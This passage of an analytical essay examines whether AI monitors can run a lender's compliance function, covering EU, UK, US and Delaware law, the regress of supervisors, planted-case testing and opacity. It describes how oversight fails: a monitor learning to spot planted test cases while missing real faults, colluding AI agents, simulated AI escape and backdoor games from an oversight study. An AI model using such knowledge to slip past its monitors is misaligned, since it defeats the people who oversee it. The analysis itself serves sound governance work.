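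Whether this would work for a control function depends on what the function is for. Liability and insurance deal well with harm that someone notices. But if a lender wrongly refuses a borrower for a plausible reason, the borrower makes no claim, and neither the company nor its insurer learns of the mistake. Finding such cases is a large part of what a compliance department does. The paper warns that a subsidiary may have too few assets to pay for the damage it causes, and that with no managers left, managerial liability can no longer restrain its risk-taking. It also predicts that setting goals will become the central problem, because an algorithm rigidly pursues whatever goal it has. Someone outside the software would have to choose that goal and notice when it was the wrong one.

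When Armour and Eidenmueller wrote, no AI seems to have legally been a company director. A Hong Kong venture capital firm announced in 2014 that it had appointed an algorithm named Vital to its board, but they report that Vital was legally only an observer.

### Directors who rely on opaque models

Langenbucher (2025), in *Ownership and Trust*, takes a position between these two. She argues that directors may rely on an AI they cannot explain as long as they "own" the decision, meaning that they weigh the AI's output as one element of their own judgement. For example, a drug company's board can invest on the strength of protein structures that the AI system AlphaFold has predicted. The board needs to know how reliable the predictions are and what it would cost to check them, but not how AlphaFold arrived at them. However, a board that commits itself in advance to following an AI's advice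 has given up its authority to a system the shareholders did not elect, even if that system is explainable and more capable than the directors.

Courts allow directors wide discretion over business judgements and much less over compliance and risk management. Langenbucher illustrates this with a case close to the lender's. A board installs an opaque model to assess credit risk, programmed to ignore protected characteristics such as sex and religion. The model may still use substitutes, such as a first name for sex or activity on Saturdays for religion. The board is free to reorganise its lending, but less free to weigh the expected profit against the expected cost of lawsuits and accept some discrimination as a business risk. Langenbucher writes that some courts might be satisfied that the model ignores the protected characteristics, while stricter ones might forbid opaque models for this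 purpose altogether.

*AI Judgment Rule(s)* (Langenbucher, 2024) examines how directors take advice. In a leading German case, an executive board followed a plan to raise capital that came from a lawyer on the company's supervisory board, and the plan turned out to be illegal. The court held that the directors bore the risk of misunderstanding the law and should have checked whether the advice was plausible. Langenbucher argues that such a check assumes a real dialogue with the adviser, which an AI does not offer, even if language models give that impression. Current models do answer objections in detail, which may make checking easier than she allows. But directors still have to compare the advice with something they know from another source, and a head of compliance whose only information comes from the AI monitor cannot do that.

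### What EU law requires

EU banking law almost explicitly bars software from heading a bank's risk management function. The Capital Requirements Directive requires the head of that function to be an independent senior manager, and it defines senior management as natural persons, the legal term for human beings. CRD VI, the directive's latest revision, requires a documented statement of every key function holder's role and duties, as A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on revised guidelines on internal governance under CRD VI* (2025) explains. The European Banking Federation (EBF), which lobbies for banks, reads CRD VI as requiring both the bank and its supervisor to assess whether the heads of internal control functions are "fit and proper".

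Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines, as Zetzsche and colleagues summarise them, the head of the function should have knowledge, skills, experience, honesty, integrity and good repute. An AI might pass a test of knowledge, but it is hard to see what its good repute would consist of. The rules are much less specific about the staff below the head, and do not specify how much of the work people must do.

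For insurers, the Solvency II directive defines a function as an internal capacity to carry out practical tasks. The definition does not mention people, so a function could consist largely of software. But whoever holds a key function must be fit and of good repute, and the directive calls these holders "persons" without adding "natural". A company is also a person in law, so the wording might seem to let a company hold the function. Zetzsche and colleagues describe a similar route in countries that allow companies to hold executive posts, where a firm could put the AI inside a company that does nothing else. Such a company would struggle to pass a test of integrity and professional experience. When an insurer outsources a key function, the European insurance authority also expects it to designate someone in-house who knows enough to challenge the provider. A lender that buys its monitor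 from a supplier could sensibly do the same.

EU rules on algorithmic trading go further, because they make automated monitoring compulsory while leaving decisions and accountability with staff. A 2017 Commission regulation requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to run an automated surveillance system that looks for signs of market manipulation. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and direct contact at all times with someone who can use the kill function, which cancels a firm's open orders. The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk control function must both monitor it in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds.

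The EU's AI Act applies across industries. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that natural persons can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding the systems' limits, disregarding their output and stopping them. Article 26 requires a firm that uses such a system to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties do not yet apply because an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The National Law Review notes that the earlier date applies to credit assessment.

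Neither article requires a person to look at every decision or forbids the overseers from using an AI monitor. The lender's 14 reviewers could therefore oversee its credit model with the monitor's help, but the lender could not name the monitor as the overseer. The monitor may be a high-risk system too if it assesses creditworthiness to check refusals, but it probably isn't if it only looks for misquoted rates.

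### What British and American rules require

Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for a firm's regulated activities and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains. Parliament created the regime after the financial crisis, and the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) describes its purpose as upholding individual accountability. Regulators can act against a manager who failed to take those steps or broke the conduct rules. According to Addleshaw Goddard, they consider whether the conduct was deliberate and whether it fell below a reasonable standard. Regulators have declined to create a separate post for AI. In many firms, attention will focus on the chief operations officer, who usually runs the technology, and the chief risk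 officer, but all senior managers remain responsible for AI in their own areas.

In July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance. The review places uses of AI on a five-level scale, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026).

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
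| Operator | Serves as a tool | Performs the task |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts with the person | Plans and acts with the AI |
| Consultant | Recommends | Decides |
| Approver | Prepares or starts an action | Authorises it |
| Observer | Acts within agreed limits | Monitors the outcomes |

Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondent wanted to change the regime's model of accountability, and the review found that the model works well at the first three levels. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* points out that greater opacity strains the model beyond those levels. The lender's monitor passes most letters without anyone approving them, so it operates at the observer level, where the regime is least certain to work. The review recommends that the FCA's own supervisory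 AI stay one level below that. The foreword to the FCA's *The Mills Review* states that full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework".

The review also says that firms and individuals remain accountable for outcomes even when they cannot directly control parts of a model's behaviour. It is less clear what a manager must do to meet that standard. In January 2026, the parliamentary committee asked the FCA to provide, by the end of the year, practical guidance on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. The FCA published findings on good practice in the autumn, but Rundle complains in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they do little to clarify what regulators expect. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a reminder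 that a firm's obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the OCC and one other agency, calls for "effective challenge" of a bank's models, meaning critical analysis by people who have the expertise and independence to do it and enough standing to get things changed. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) repeats the exclusion. A bank's own governance practices should determine the controls on such systems. The guidance would therefore apply to a traditional statistical credit model but not to a language model that checks that model's decisions.

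The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers, and is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They plan to ask the industry for information about generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

### The board's duty in Delaware

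Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law requires directors to be natural persons. Armour and Eidenmueller note that a company's charter can change who manages it and, on one reading, can eliminate the board. These provisions do not specify who must head a compliance department.

However, directors have a duty of oversight, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. They must try in good faith to ensure that the company has reporting systems that give the board timely and accurate information about compliance. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court emphasised that directors cannot delegate this duty and need some board-level mechanism for oversight. They are liable only if they act in bad faith, either by never setting up a reporting system or by consciously failing to oversee the company once they have one.

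Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that AI monitoring leaves this standard unchanged but changes what counts as evidence. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that the monitor never raised, so a missed risk alone does not make them liable. If they learn that the monitor is missing faults and do nothing, a court may infer that they disregarded the problem. Matera adds that fewer alerts can be as worrying as more.

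This focus on what directors knew is hard to apply to a control function without people. Armour and Eidenmueller observe that algorithms act in neither good nor bad faith. If evidence of a rising miss rate reaches only software, no person has ignored it. That probably wouldn't protect the directors, because a system in which bad news never reaches a person is hard to describe as a good-faith attempt to keep the board informed. Even so, the duty is easy to meet, and Armour and Eidenmueller doubt that a test of good faith gives directors much reason to take compliance seriously.

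### The lender's three choices and its 20 missed faults

If the lender is a bank, all these bodies of law allow its compliance officers to use AI as a tool. They also allow the monitor to examine every case under a head of compliance who tests it and can overrule it. In the EU, from December 2027, the lender will also need competent people with authority over the credit model itself.

EU law prohibits a bank from running its risk management function without people. A control function without people is also incompatible with the British regime, which requires a named individual to hold responsible. In the United States, neither the model guidance nor Delaware's company statute forbids it outright, but some narrower rules require a person. Banks, for example, must designate an individual responsible for compliance with money-laundering law.

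The law works least well when the head of compliance simply signs what the AI monitor writes. She has the right title and may have passed her fitness assessment years ago, when she still had a staff. In Britain, a regulator can act against her for failing to take reasonable steps, but it will often have no reason to investigate until borrowers have been harmed.

The 20 faults the monitor misses each day add up to about 5,000 in a working year. The lender is answerable to the borrowers because it made the loans and sent the letters, and the departments whose agents made the errors have to correct them. The head of compliance is answerable for the decision to rely on a monitor with a 10% miss rate and for the tests that produced that figure, but no individual is liable simply because the monitor missed a fault.

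Addleshaw Goddard discusses a similar decision, in which a senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in tests, after advice that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the average wait from a month to two days and gives 95% of customers the same result as before, but fails the other 5% badly. The firm considers the manager's personal culpability arguable, but sees strong arguments against it. At the lender, 5% of cases would be 10,000 a day, so a manager who has knowingly accepted 20 should have a better defence. Her position would be much worse if she knew that most of the 20 were refusals of applicants of one religion because, by Langenbucher's reasoning, discrimination is not a business risk that a low average can offset.

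The directors' legal position depends on what they are told. The reviewer who samples cases the monitor has passed should find a missed fault only about once a quarter. If she finds four in a month and the board hears of it but leaves the monitor unchanged, the directors have ignored the kind of warning that Matera describes. If the lender has already cut her job, they will never receive that warning, and they may have to explain to a court how they expected to learn of the missed faults.

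## The regress argument and the ways it can end

The reviewer checks the monitor by reading cases it has passed, but she can fail too. If she reports nothing for six months, the board cannot tell whether the monitor is good or she is careless. Someone should therefore check her work, and someone else should check that person's. This worry is much older than AI, and its usual form is the Latin question of who will guard the guardians. In *AI auditing AI*, an article about government uses of AI, Shark asks, "If one AI audits another, who audits the auditor?"

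### The premises

A rhetorical question hides what it assumes. As an argument against automated control, the regress needs four premises:

1. Every system that can fail without anyone noticing needs a supervisor.
2. An AI monitor can fail without anyone noticing.
3. If the monitor's supervisor is another AI system, that system can also fail without anyone noticing, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on at every level.
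4. No firm can run an endless chain of supervisors.

AI systems alone therefore cannot give every system the supervisor it needs. At some level, the firm has to leave a system unsupervised or use something other than AI to supervise it. Many people conclude that the top supervisor must be human, and Shark also makes human judgement the final arbiter.

That last step needs a fifth premise, that people don't need supervisors, and banks don't operate on that assumption. The argument works just as well if "person" replaces "AI system" in the second and third premises. Internal auditors examine the compliance department, the board oversees the auditors, a regulator inspects the bank, and a parliament questions the regulator. All of them can fail unnoticed, yet no one concludes that people are unfit to work in compliance. So the regress alone cannot show that AI is unfit either. An objection specific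 to AI has to show that AI fails more often or less visibly than people do in supervisory roles, or that the usual ways of ending the regress work less well for AI supervisors.

The first premise is the weak one. If it means that every supervisor must always have another above it, no institution has ever met the standard. A more reasonable version is that every system needs enough checking to reveal a serious failure in time. A firm can meet that standard without an endless chain of supervisors, although every way of doing so has drawbacks.

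### What happens along a chain

Extra levels of supervision add less work than they might seem to. The invented lender's reviewers judge 2,178 alerts a day. If each level rechecks 5% of the cases that the level below has judged, a second level would recheck 109 a day, a third five or six, and a fourth about one every four days. However many levels the lender adds, together they would recheck no more than about 115 cases a day, which is less than one reviewer's work.

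Reliability is harder to preserve. Suppose an auditor tells the board that the head of compliance does her job well. She rates a supervising AI system as reliable, that system rates a second monitor as reliable, the second monitor rates the first as reliable, and the first monitor approves the agents' letters. If each of these five judgments is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With 14 judgments, it falls below half.

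The 77% is the chance that all of the board's reasons are sound, and the letters may be fine even when one of the reasons isn't. The errors may also tend to occur together, in which case the figure is higher than 77%, though it cannot exceed 95%. Even so, adding a level to a chain of this kind never makes the board's reasons stronger. (Several monitors that each examine the same letter are a different arrangement, and can do better than one.)

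The lender could demand more reliable links, since five links at 99% each give 95% overall. It could also use fewer links. If the head of compliance tests the first monitor herself, on cases whose answers she knows, she no longer needs the supervising system or the second monitor to check it. That leaves three links and raises the overall figure to 86%, even if each link is no more reliable than before.

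AI researchers still build chains of supervisors because they expect models that people cannot judge directly. They hope that a weaker model they trust can supervise a somewhat stronger one, which would then supervise one stronger still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would work. It represents supervision as four games between a supervising model and a model trying to defeat it, and rates each model in each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the time. The paper then estimates how those ratings rise with a model's general ability, measured by its score in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models.

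The table gives their estimates for a final system 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Chance that supervision succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debating models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
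| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher success rate than the others, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. On these estimates, supervision across a gap of that size mostly fails, and success rates fall further as the gap grows.

Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for its steps. Each extra step makes the gaps in ability smaller but adds another place to fail. Their formula shows this trade-off in a game where a supervisor has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and where skill at the game rises point for point with general ability on both sides. Against a system 400 points more able, the supervisor's advantage is gone and a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, each of the two steps succeeds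 76% of the time, and the chain succeeds 58% of the time. With two intermediate models, each of the three steps succeeds 82% of the time, but the chain's success rate drops to 56%.

If the supervisor starts with no advantage, adding steps to the chain makes success less likely. One step across the same gap succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps succeed 6% of the time. A chain of AI supervisors therefore helps only where supervising is easier than evading supervision, and Engels and colleagues found that this varies by task. In three of the games, supervisors gained more from greater general ability than their opponents did. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more because abler models wrote more backdoors that worked, though they did not hide them any better.

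These percentages are not forecasts. The models misbehaved because the researchers had instructed them to, and the games are much simpler than real supervision. The researchers played out only single steps and calculated the results for chains by treating the steps as independent. The models are also well behind those of late 2026. The lender's position is different because it can buy a monitor at least as capable as the agents that write its letters, and those agents probably aren't trying to get past it. But the method of combining the odds across steps still applies to the lender.

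### Trusting someone without a check

The simplest way to end the regress is to stop at some supervisor and trust them. Every firm does this somewhere, usually without deciding to. The drawback is that the firm discovers failures at that level only through the harm they cause.

Whether the levels below would still work depends on why people do their jobs. David Hume advised that in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave". *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem* (Brennan, 2000) quotes this line in its discussion of why economists who study politics treat the guarding of guardians as a central question. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) analyzes what happens if everyone in a chain of monitors is a knave.

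In this model, one monitor investigates a possible crime, a second investigates whether the first had grounds for an accusation, a third investigates the second, and so on. Investigating takes effort, the monitors care only about their own gain, and a monitor who catches the one below can take a bribe to keep quiet. A monitor will refuse the bribe only if the reward for speaking up is at least as large as the fine the culprit would otherwise pay. But a large reward also tempts a monitor to accuse without investigating, so the fine for a baseless accusation has to be larger than the reward. Because of that larger fine, the next monitor up needs a larger reward. The sums grow without limit, and since no society can pay unlimited rewards, Strulovici concludes that no one will guard the guardians.

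For a firm, the growing sums matter less than the step in the proof showing that if any monitor never investigates honestly, the monitors below it have no reason to either. A real chain ends with a monitor whom nobody checks and who would gain nothing by investigating honestly. The monitor one level down can foresee this and stops making an effort too, and so does each monitor below, for the same reason.

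Firms do not usually collapse like this, presumably because many people do careful work even when nobody is checking. Strulovici also concludes that institutions depend on some ethical behaviour. A firm that ends its chain by trusting someone should therefore choose a person with reasons other than pay to be honest. An AI monitor has no use for a bribe, but trusting it without a check means trusting its training, and the supervisor was supposed to find out whether that training worked.

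### Supervisors who check each other

A chain of supervisors needs no last member if it forms a loop. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed such a loop in his 2007 Nobel lecture. In Strulovici's summary, B monitors A, C monitors how B monitors A, and A monitors how C monitors B. Everyone has a supervisor, and the firm needs only three people. Strulovici objects that each person has some power over their own supervisor, which gives all three a reason to go easy on one another.

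*Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (Varian, 1989) describes a successful case of people checking each other. The Grameen Bank of Bangladesh lent small sums to villagers in groups of about five. Two members borrowed first, and the others could borrow only if those two repaid. The bank recovered 98% of its loans, while conventional lenders in the country recovered 30 to 40%. The bank also differed from those lenders in other ways, so these figures don't show how much mutual monitoring contributed, but the mechanism is plausible. Neighbours knew far more about each other than a loan officer could learn at a reasonable cost, and they lost their own loans if they chose partners who didn't repay.

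Varian also calculated when the arrangement fails. Suppose the bank interviews one member of each group at random and lends to the whole group if that person is a good risk. A bad risk can then bribe the others to let them join. In the simplest version of the model, the good members refuse the bribe only if their own projects would return more than twice what they borrow. Otherwise, they take the money and hope the bank doesn't interview the bad risk.

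Two AI monitors that check each other have no loan to lose, which is what made the villagers careful. They also may not know more about each other than the firm does. Bribery is less of a worry with software than with people, but AI agents may still collude. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) raises this risk for agents that create other agents to help them. The more ordinary danger is that both monitors make the same mistakes and confirm each other's verdicts without colluding.

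A firm can also have its oversight system measure itself. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents in large firms, calls for this because "an ungoverned governor fails silently". The system would record, for instance, whether staff answer escalations on time and how well they perform in drills where they have to override an agent. These measurements are useful, and a drill is a real test, but a department that reports on its own response times is still evaluating itself.

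### A supervisor who bears the loss

Perhaps nobody needs to watch a supervisor who bears the financial loss when something goes wrong. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz made this argument about firms in 1972. When people work as a team, it is hard to tell who is shirking, so the team needs a monitor. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) recounts their proposal for keeping the monitor honest. The monitor keeps whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, so she loses money if she overlooks shirking.

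Rahman objects that the owner also pays the workers. Bearing the loss makes her attentive, but if their wages depend on her report of how hard they worked, she gains by understating their effort.

The lender could try something similar by making the supplier of its monitor pay for every fault the monitor misses. The supplier would then have as much reason to dispute what counts as a fault as to build a good monitor, and both reasons would be strong. It would also pay only for faults that someone discovers. If borrowers notice five of the 20 missed each day, the supplier can save money by working on those five and ignoring the other 15.

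The supplier may also pass the risk on. Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control Of Impersonal Trust*, observed that banks which sell their loans to other investors have less reason to lend carefully, and that the buyers seldom know the borrowers well enough to judge the risk. A supplier insured against missed faults is in much the same position, unless the insurer tests the monitor before setting a price.

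### Outsiders with their own interest in the truth

Some people check the lender's letters without being asked. A borrower compares the quoted rate with her contract because her own money is at stake. A rival lender wants to find creditworthy applicants the first lender wrongly refused, and a debt adviser who sees the same odd refusal several times will start asking questions. None of them needs a supervisor to stay motivated, so checking by outsiders can end the regress with few extra resources.

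However, outsiders see only what reaches them, often late. According to Shapiro, people who depend on others can rarely check on them because they aren't present when the work is done, they lack the expertise to judge it, and they may deal with a firm only once, while the firm deals with thousands of people like them. They rely instead on what she calls the guardians of trust, such as professional rules, licensing, inspectors, auditors and insurance.

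The guardians bring the regress back, because people have to trust them too. In Shapiro's account, they create new opportunities for abuse, and when one fails, the usual response is to appoint and trust another. An outside audit of the lender's monitor would have the same weakness, especially if the lender chose and paid the auditor. Shark favours independent auditors for AI, modelled on financial audit. They are probably better than self-assessment, but financial auditors have, and need, supervisors of their own.

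Outsiders are most useful when they know something the firm does not and lose by staying silent. At the lender, this makes them a fairly good check on misquoted rates but a poor one on wrongful refusals, which often go unnoticed.

### Testing the supervisor with planted cases

Economists had struggled to explain how a firm could pay a monitor for careful work that nobody else can observe. Rahman (2012) illustrates the problem with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with the bills every night, and she has no time to check it herself. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting. A bonus for reporting no mismatch has the same defect. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

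Ann's solution is to secretly take some money out of the till on certain nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

The general version has an employer, a worker and a monitor. The employer usually tells the worker to work, but sometimes secretly orders him to shirk. The monitor doesn't know which order the worker received, and earns a reward only if his report matches it. If a check costs the monitor *c* and the employer orders shirking in a share *q* of cases, Rahman's contract pays *c*/*q* for correctly reporting shirking and *c*/(1 − *q*) for correctly reporting work, so rarer orders to shirk require a larger reward for reporting them.

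Suppose that each check takes 10 units of a monitor's time and effort, and that 5% of cases are planted. The rewards for correct reports, in the same units, are then 200 for a planted case and about 10.53 for an honest one. A monitor who checks every case receives an average of 20 per case, or 10 after subtracting the effort. One who never checks and always gives the same answer also averages 10, so raising both rewards makes checking the better choice.

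Penalties lead to the same number. A monitor who passes everything unchecked saves 10 on every case but misses the 5% that are planted. To cancel that saving, 5% of the penalty for a miss must be at least 10, so the penalty must be at least 200. The employer also needs a penalty of at least 10.53 for a false alarm, or the monitor could avoid all effort by flagging everything. If only 1% of cases are planted, the minimum penalty for a miss rises to 1,000. If 5% are planted but even a careful check misses one fault in ten, the minimum is 222, and careful monitors will sometimes have to pay it.

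This ends the regress because the employer knows the right answer without investigating. Ann took the money, so she knows it is missing. She can test Bob even if she is worse at counting than he is, and she doesn't need another counter to check him.

Rahman's proof also addresses the worry that the monitor might cheat in a way that no planted case would reveal. Suppose Bob has found a lazy method that produces the same reports as honest counting, whatever Ann and the staff do. Then his method catches missing money as well as counting does, and Ann has no reason to care. If the method gives different reports in some situation, Ann can create that situation and catch him. The argument would start again if Bob could always find another undetectable shortcut, but he has a finite number of options and eventually runs out of ones that benefit him.

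The scheme loses the work of people ordered to shirk, although a lender could plant a faulty letter and hold it back before it reached a borrower. The necessary penalties may be larger than any employee could pay. The scheme also fails if the worker tells the monitor what his secret orders were. Rahman shows that different payments can remove the worker's reason to volunteer this, but no payments can stop the monitor from buying the information.

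Someone also has to check whoever plants the cases, since a manager who wants good results can plant easy ones. But the planter's work is much easier to inspect than the monitor's, because it consists of a list of cases with their correct answers. An auditor can read the list afterwards and judge whether the faults were realistic.

### What carries over to AI monitors

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling agents, in the legal and economic sense of people who act for others, will work on AI agents. Like Zetzsche and colleagues, he thinks penalties have little effect on software, and he warns that an AI built to pursue money would have its own conflicts of interest. He adds that the problem is often that an AI agent can't do the task, which no penalty will fix.

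Kolt considers using AI agents to monitor other AI agents promising but potentially dangerous, because the monitors carry the same risks as the agents they watch. The monitors can fail in unfamiliar situations, and people can manipulate them. If firms rely more on agents because monitors are watching them, a failure of the monitors will do more damage.

Rahman's threat of a 200 penalty therefore has no effect on the lender's monitor, but planting faults is still useful for measuring how often the monitor misses them. If the compliance department plants 500 known faults among the day's cases and the monitor misses 50, the department has good evidence of a miss rate of about 10% on faults of that kind. If that rate is too high, the department can retrain or replace the monitor, neither of which requires the monitor to care about penalties.

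Planting also works in training, where rewards do shape a model's behaviour. If a developer trains a monitor on cases of which 5% are faulty and rewards every correct verdict equally, a model that passes everything earns 95% of the possible reward without learning anything about faults. Rahman's payments correct this. With a reward of 200 for each fault caught and 10.53 for each faultless case passed, a model that always gives the same verdict earns only half as much as a perfect one. But the rewards stop when training stops. Bob has to count tonight because Ann may have taken money tonight, while a trained monitor keeps whatever habits it acquired, good or bad.

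If planted letters differ from real ones in some regular way, such as an unusual account number, a monitor can learn to recognise them and do well on the test while missing real faults. This is similar to the worker telling the monitor about his secret orders, but it requires no bribe or conspiracy. In Rahman's proof, an undetectable shortcut is harmless only because the employer can create any situation that would expose it, but a compliance department can plant only the faults it has thought of.

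In other respects, software is easier to test than a person. Before relying on the monitor, the lender can run a copy of it on thousands of planted cases overnight, then repeat the test with small changes to find out which ones affect the results. A compliance officer would not agree to this much testing. The results hold only for the version tested, so the lender has to test again whenever the supplier changes the model.

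Penalties can still apply to the company that supplies the monitor, and they can be much smaller than a human monitor would require. A supplier can save money by secretly running a smaller, cheaper model, much as Bob can save effort by not counting the till. Suppose a careful check costs the supplier one cent more than a careless one that misses every fault. If 5% of cases are planted, a penalty of 20 cents per miss removes the gain from skimping. Even if the lender plants only 20 faults among its 200,000 daily cases, $100 per miss is enough. At that rate of planting, a human monitor whose checks cost $10 each would have to face a penalty of $100,000. Because automated checks are so cheap, such a contract is practical for a supplier even though it would be absurd for an employee, as long as the lender's own staff choose the planted cases and the supplier cannot tell which they are.

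## Whether each automated monitor adds another opaque layer

Testing a monitor with planted faults shows the lender how often the monitor is wrong but not how it reaches its verdicts. Some critics think this defeats the purpose of automated monitoring. The lender bought the monitor because it could not follow everything its agents did, and if it can't follow the monitor either, it now has two systems that nobody understands.

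### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output well enough to check it. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep the system's workings secret, the people concerned may lack the technical training to understand them, or machine learning itself and its scale may make them hard to understand.

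One monitor can have all three problems. The supplier may refuse to disclose the monitor's instructions, the lender's head of compliance may be a lawyer who can't assess a statistical report, and the supplier's own engineers may be unable to say why the model passed a particular letter. The lender can fix the first problem in the contract and the second by hiring a statistician. Only the third is a limit of the technology. Even then, the Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone points out in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), engineers can describe what data went in, how they tested the system and how often it makes mistakes. Cofone considers deliberate secrecy the most consequential of the three.

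The Financial Stability Board's June draft separates explainability from transparency. Explainability is the extent to which people can understand how a system gets from inputs to outputs. Transparency is the extent to which the people concerned receive appropriate information about the system. A system can have either without the other. If a developer publishes a language model's code, training data and parameters, the model is transparent, but people may still be unable to explain why it flagged a particular letter. A secret rule to refuse every applicant who has moved house twice in a year would be explainable but not transparent.

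### The objection

The trade publication Reworked quotes Hays, who has done research at Salesforce, as warning that decisions become "harder to trace with each layer you add". Shark asks how anyone can ensure accountability when the AI auditors may themselves be opaque. Amberg (2026), in *Frontier Questions 001*, a post on a European Commission forum, points out that the software that enforces firms' AI rules can contain errors, change over time and run with different settings in different firms. Another post on that forum, *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* (2026), argues that automated oversight runs on the same unreliable kind of model as the systems it oversees. In its account, the firm shows its regulator a clean report that no system in the chain has compared with the facts.

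Together, these worries form an argument with three premises: the monitor is opaque, nobody should trust a verdict without understanding how the monitor reached it, and the monitor leaves the supervised system as hard to understand as before. If all three hold, each new monitor would add something unexplained without making the supervised system any clearer, so a firm with ten monitors would be worse off than a firm with none.

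Hays is right that a chain is harder to trace. If a wrong rate reaches a borrower, the lender has to find out both why the agent wrote it and why the monitor passed it. But the monitor also cuts the number of faulty letters reaching borrowers from 200 a day to 20. Each of those 20 involves two unexplained mistakes instead of one, so the total falls from 200 to 40. The monitor's 1,998 false alarms are also unexplained, although a reviewer can settle each one by reading the file. The lender therefore has fewer unexplained events if it counts only the mistakes behind faulty letters, and more if it also counts false alarms. Borrowers presumably care most about the faulty letters.

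The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) argues that critics who compare AI monitoring to letting the police govern themselves are right only if the oversight is opaque and refers only to itself. It calls for monitors that are independent of what they watch, rules and thresholds set by people, and logs that people can inspect. Logs would address part of Hays's complaint, because they record which monitor passed a letter, when, and under which instructions. They don't record why a language model judged the letter acceptable, so they make the monitor more transparent but not much more explainable.

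### Trusting a verdict without following the reasoning

People often rely on verdicts without understanding how they were reached. A doctor can trust a pregnancy test without knowing its chemistry, because within a few months it becomes clear whether the patient was pregnant, and the manufacturer can count how often the test was right. Langenbucher's directors could rely on AlphaFold for much the same reason.

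Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, define the black box problem as the risk that an AI produces undesirable results that people fail to recognise or anticipate, because they have difficulty understanding how it works or because it operates without their supervision. On this definition, the danger is a bad result that nobody notices. People can notice one by understanding the system, but comparing the result with the correct answer is usually easier.

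The comparison requires the lender to learn the correct answer in time. It can check a quoted rate against the borrower's file in seconds. But if the credit department approves a loan, the lender may wait years to learn whether the borrower repays, and if the department refuses, the lender never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The lender could approve a few hundred refused applicants at random to find out, but it would lose money on some of them and leave them with debts they can't pay.

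Cofone's main example comes from American health insurance. A subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used an AI tool called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after a hospital stay. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed against a refusal of cover won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean fewer than 200 appeals and at most about 180 reversals. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% rate shouldn't be applied to those who didn't. The share of wrong refusals among them could be much lower and still amount to thousands of people.

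The medical news outlet STAT also found that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. If staff met that target, the tool would have looked almost perfect to anyone who compared its predictions with the actual stays. That comparison would have been useless as a test of accuracy, because the predictions had helped determine how long patients stayed.

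But nobody needed to look inside nH Predict to suspect the problem. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the tool went live, and the company had that figure in its records. Cofone sees the case as one of secrecy, since ordinary performance data would have alerted people years earlier.

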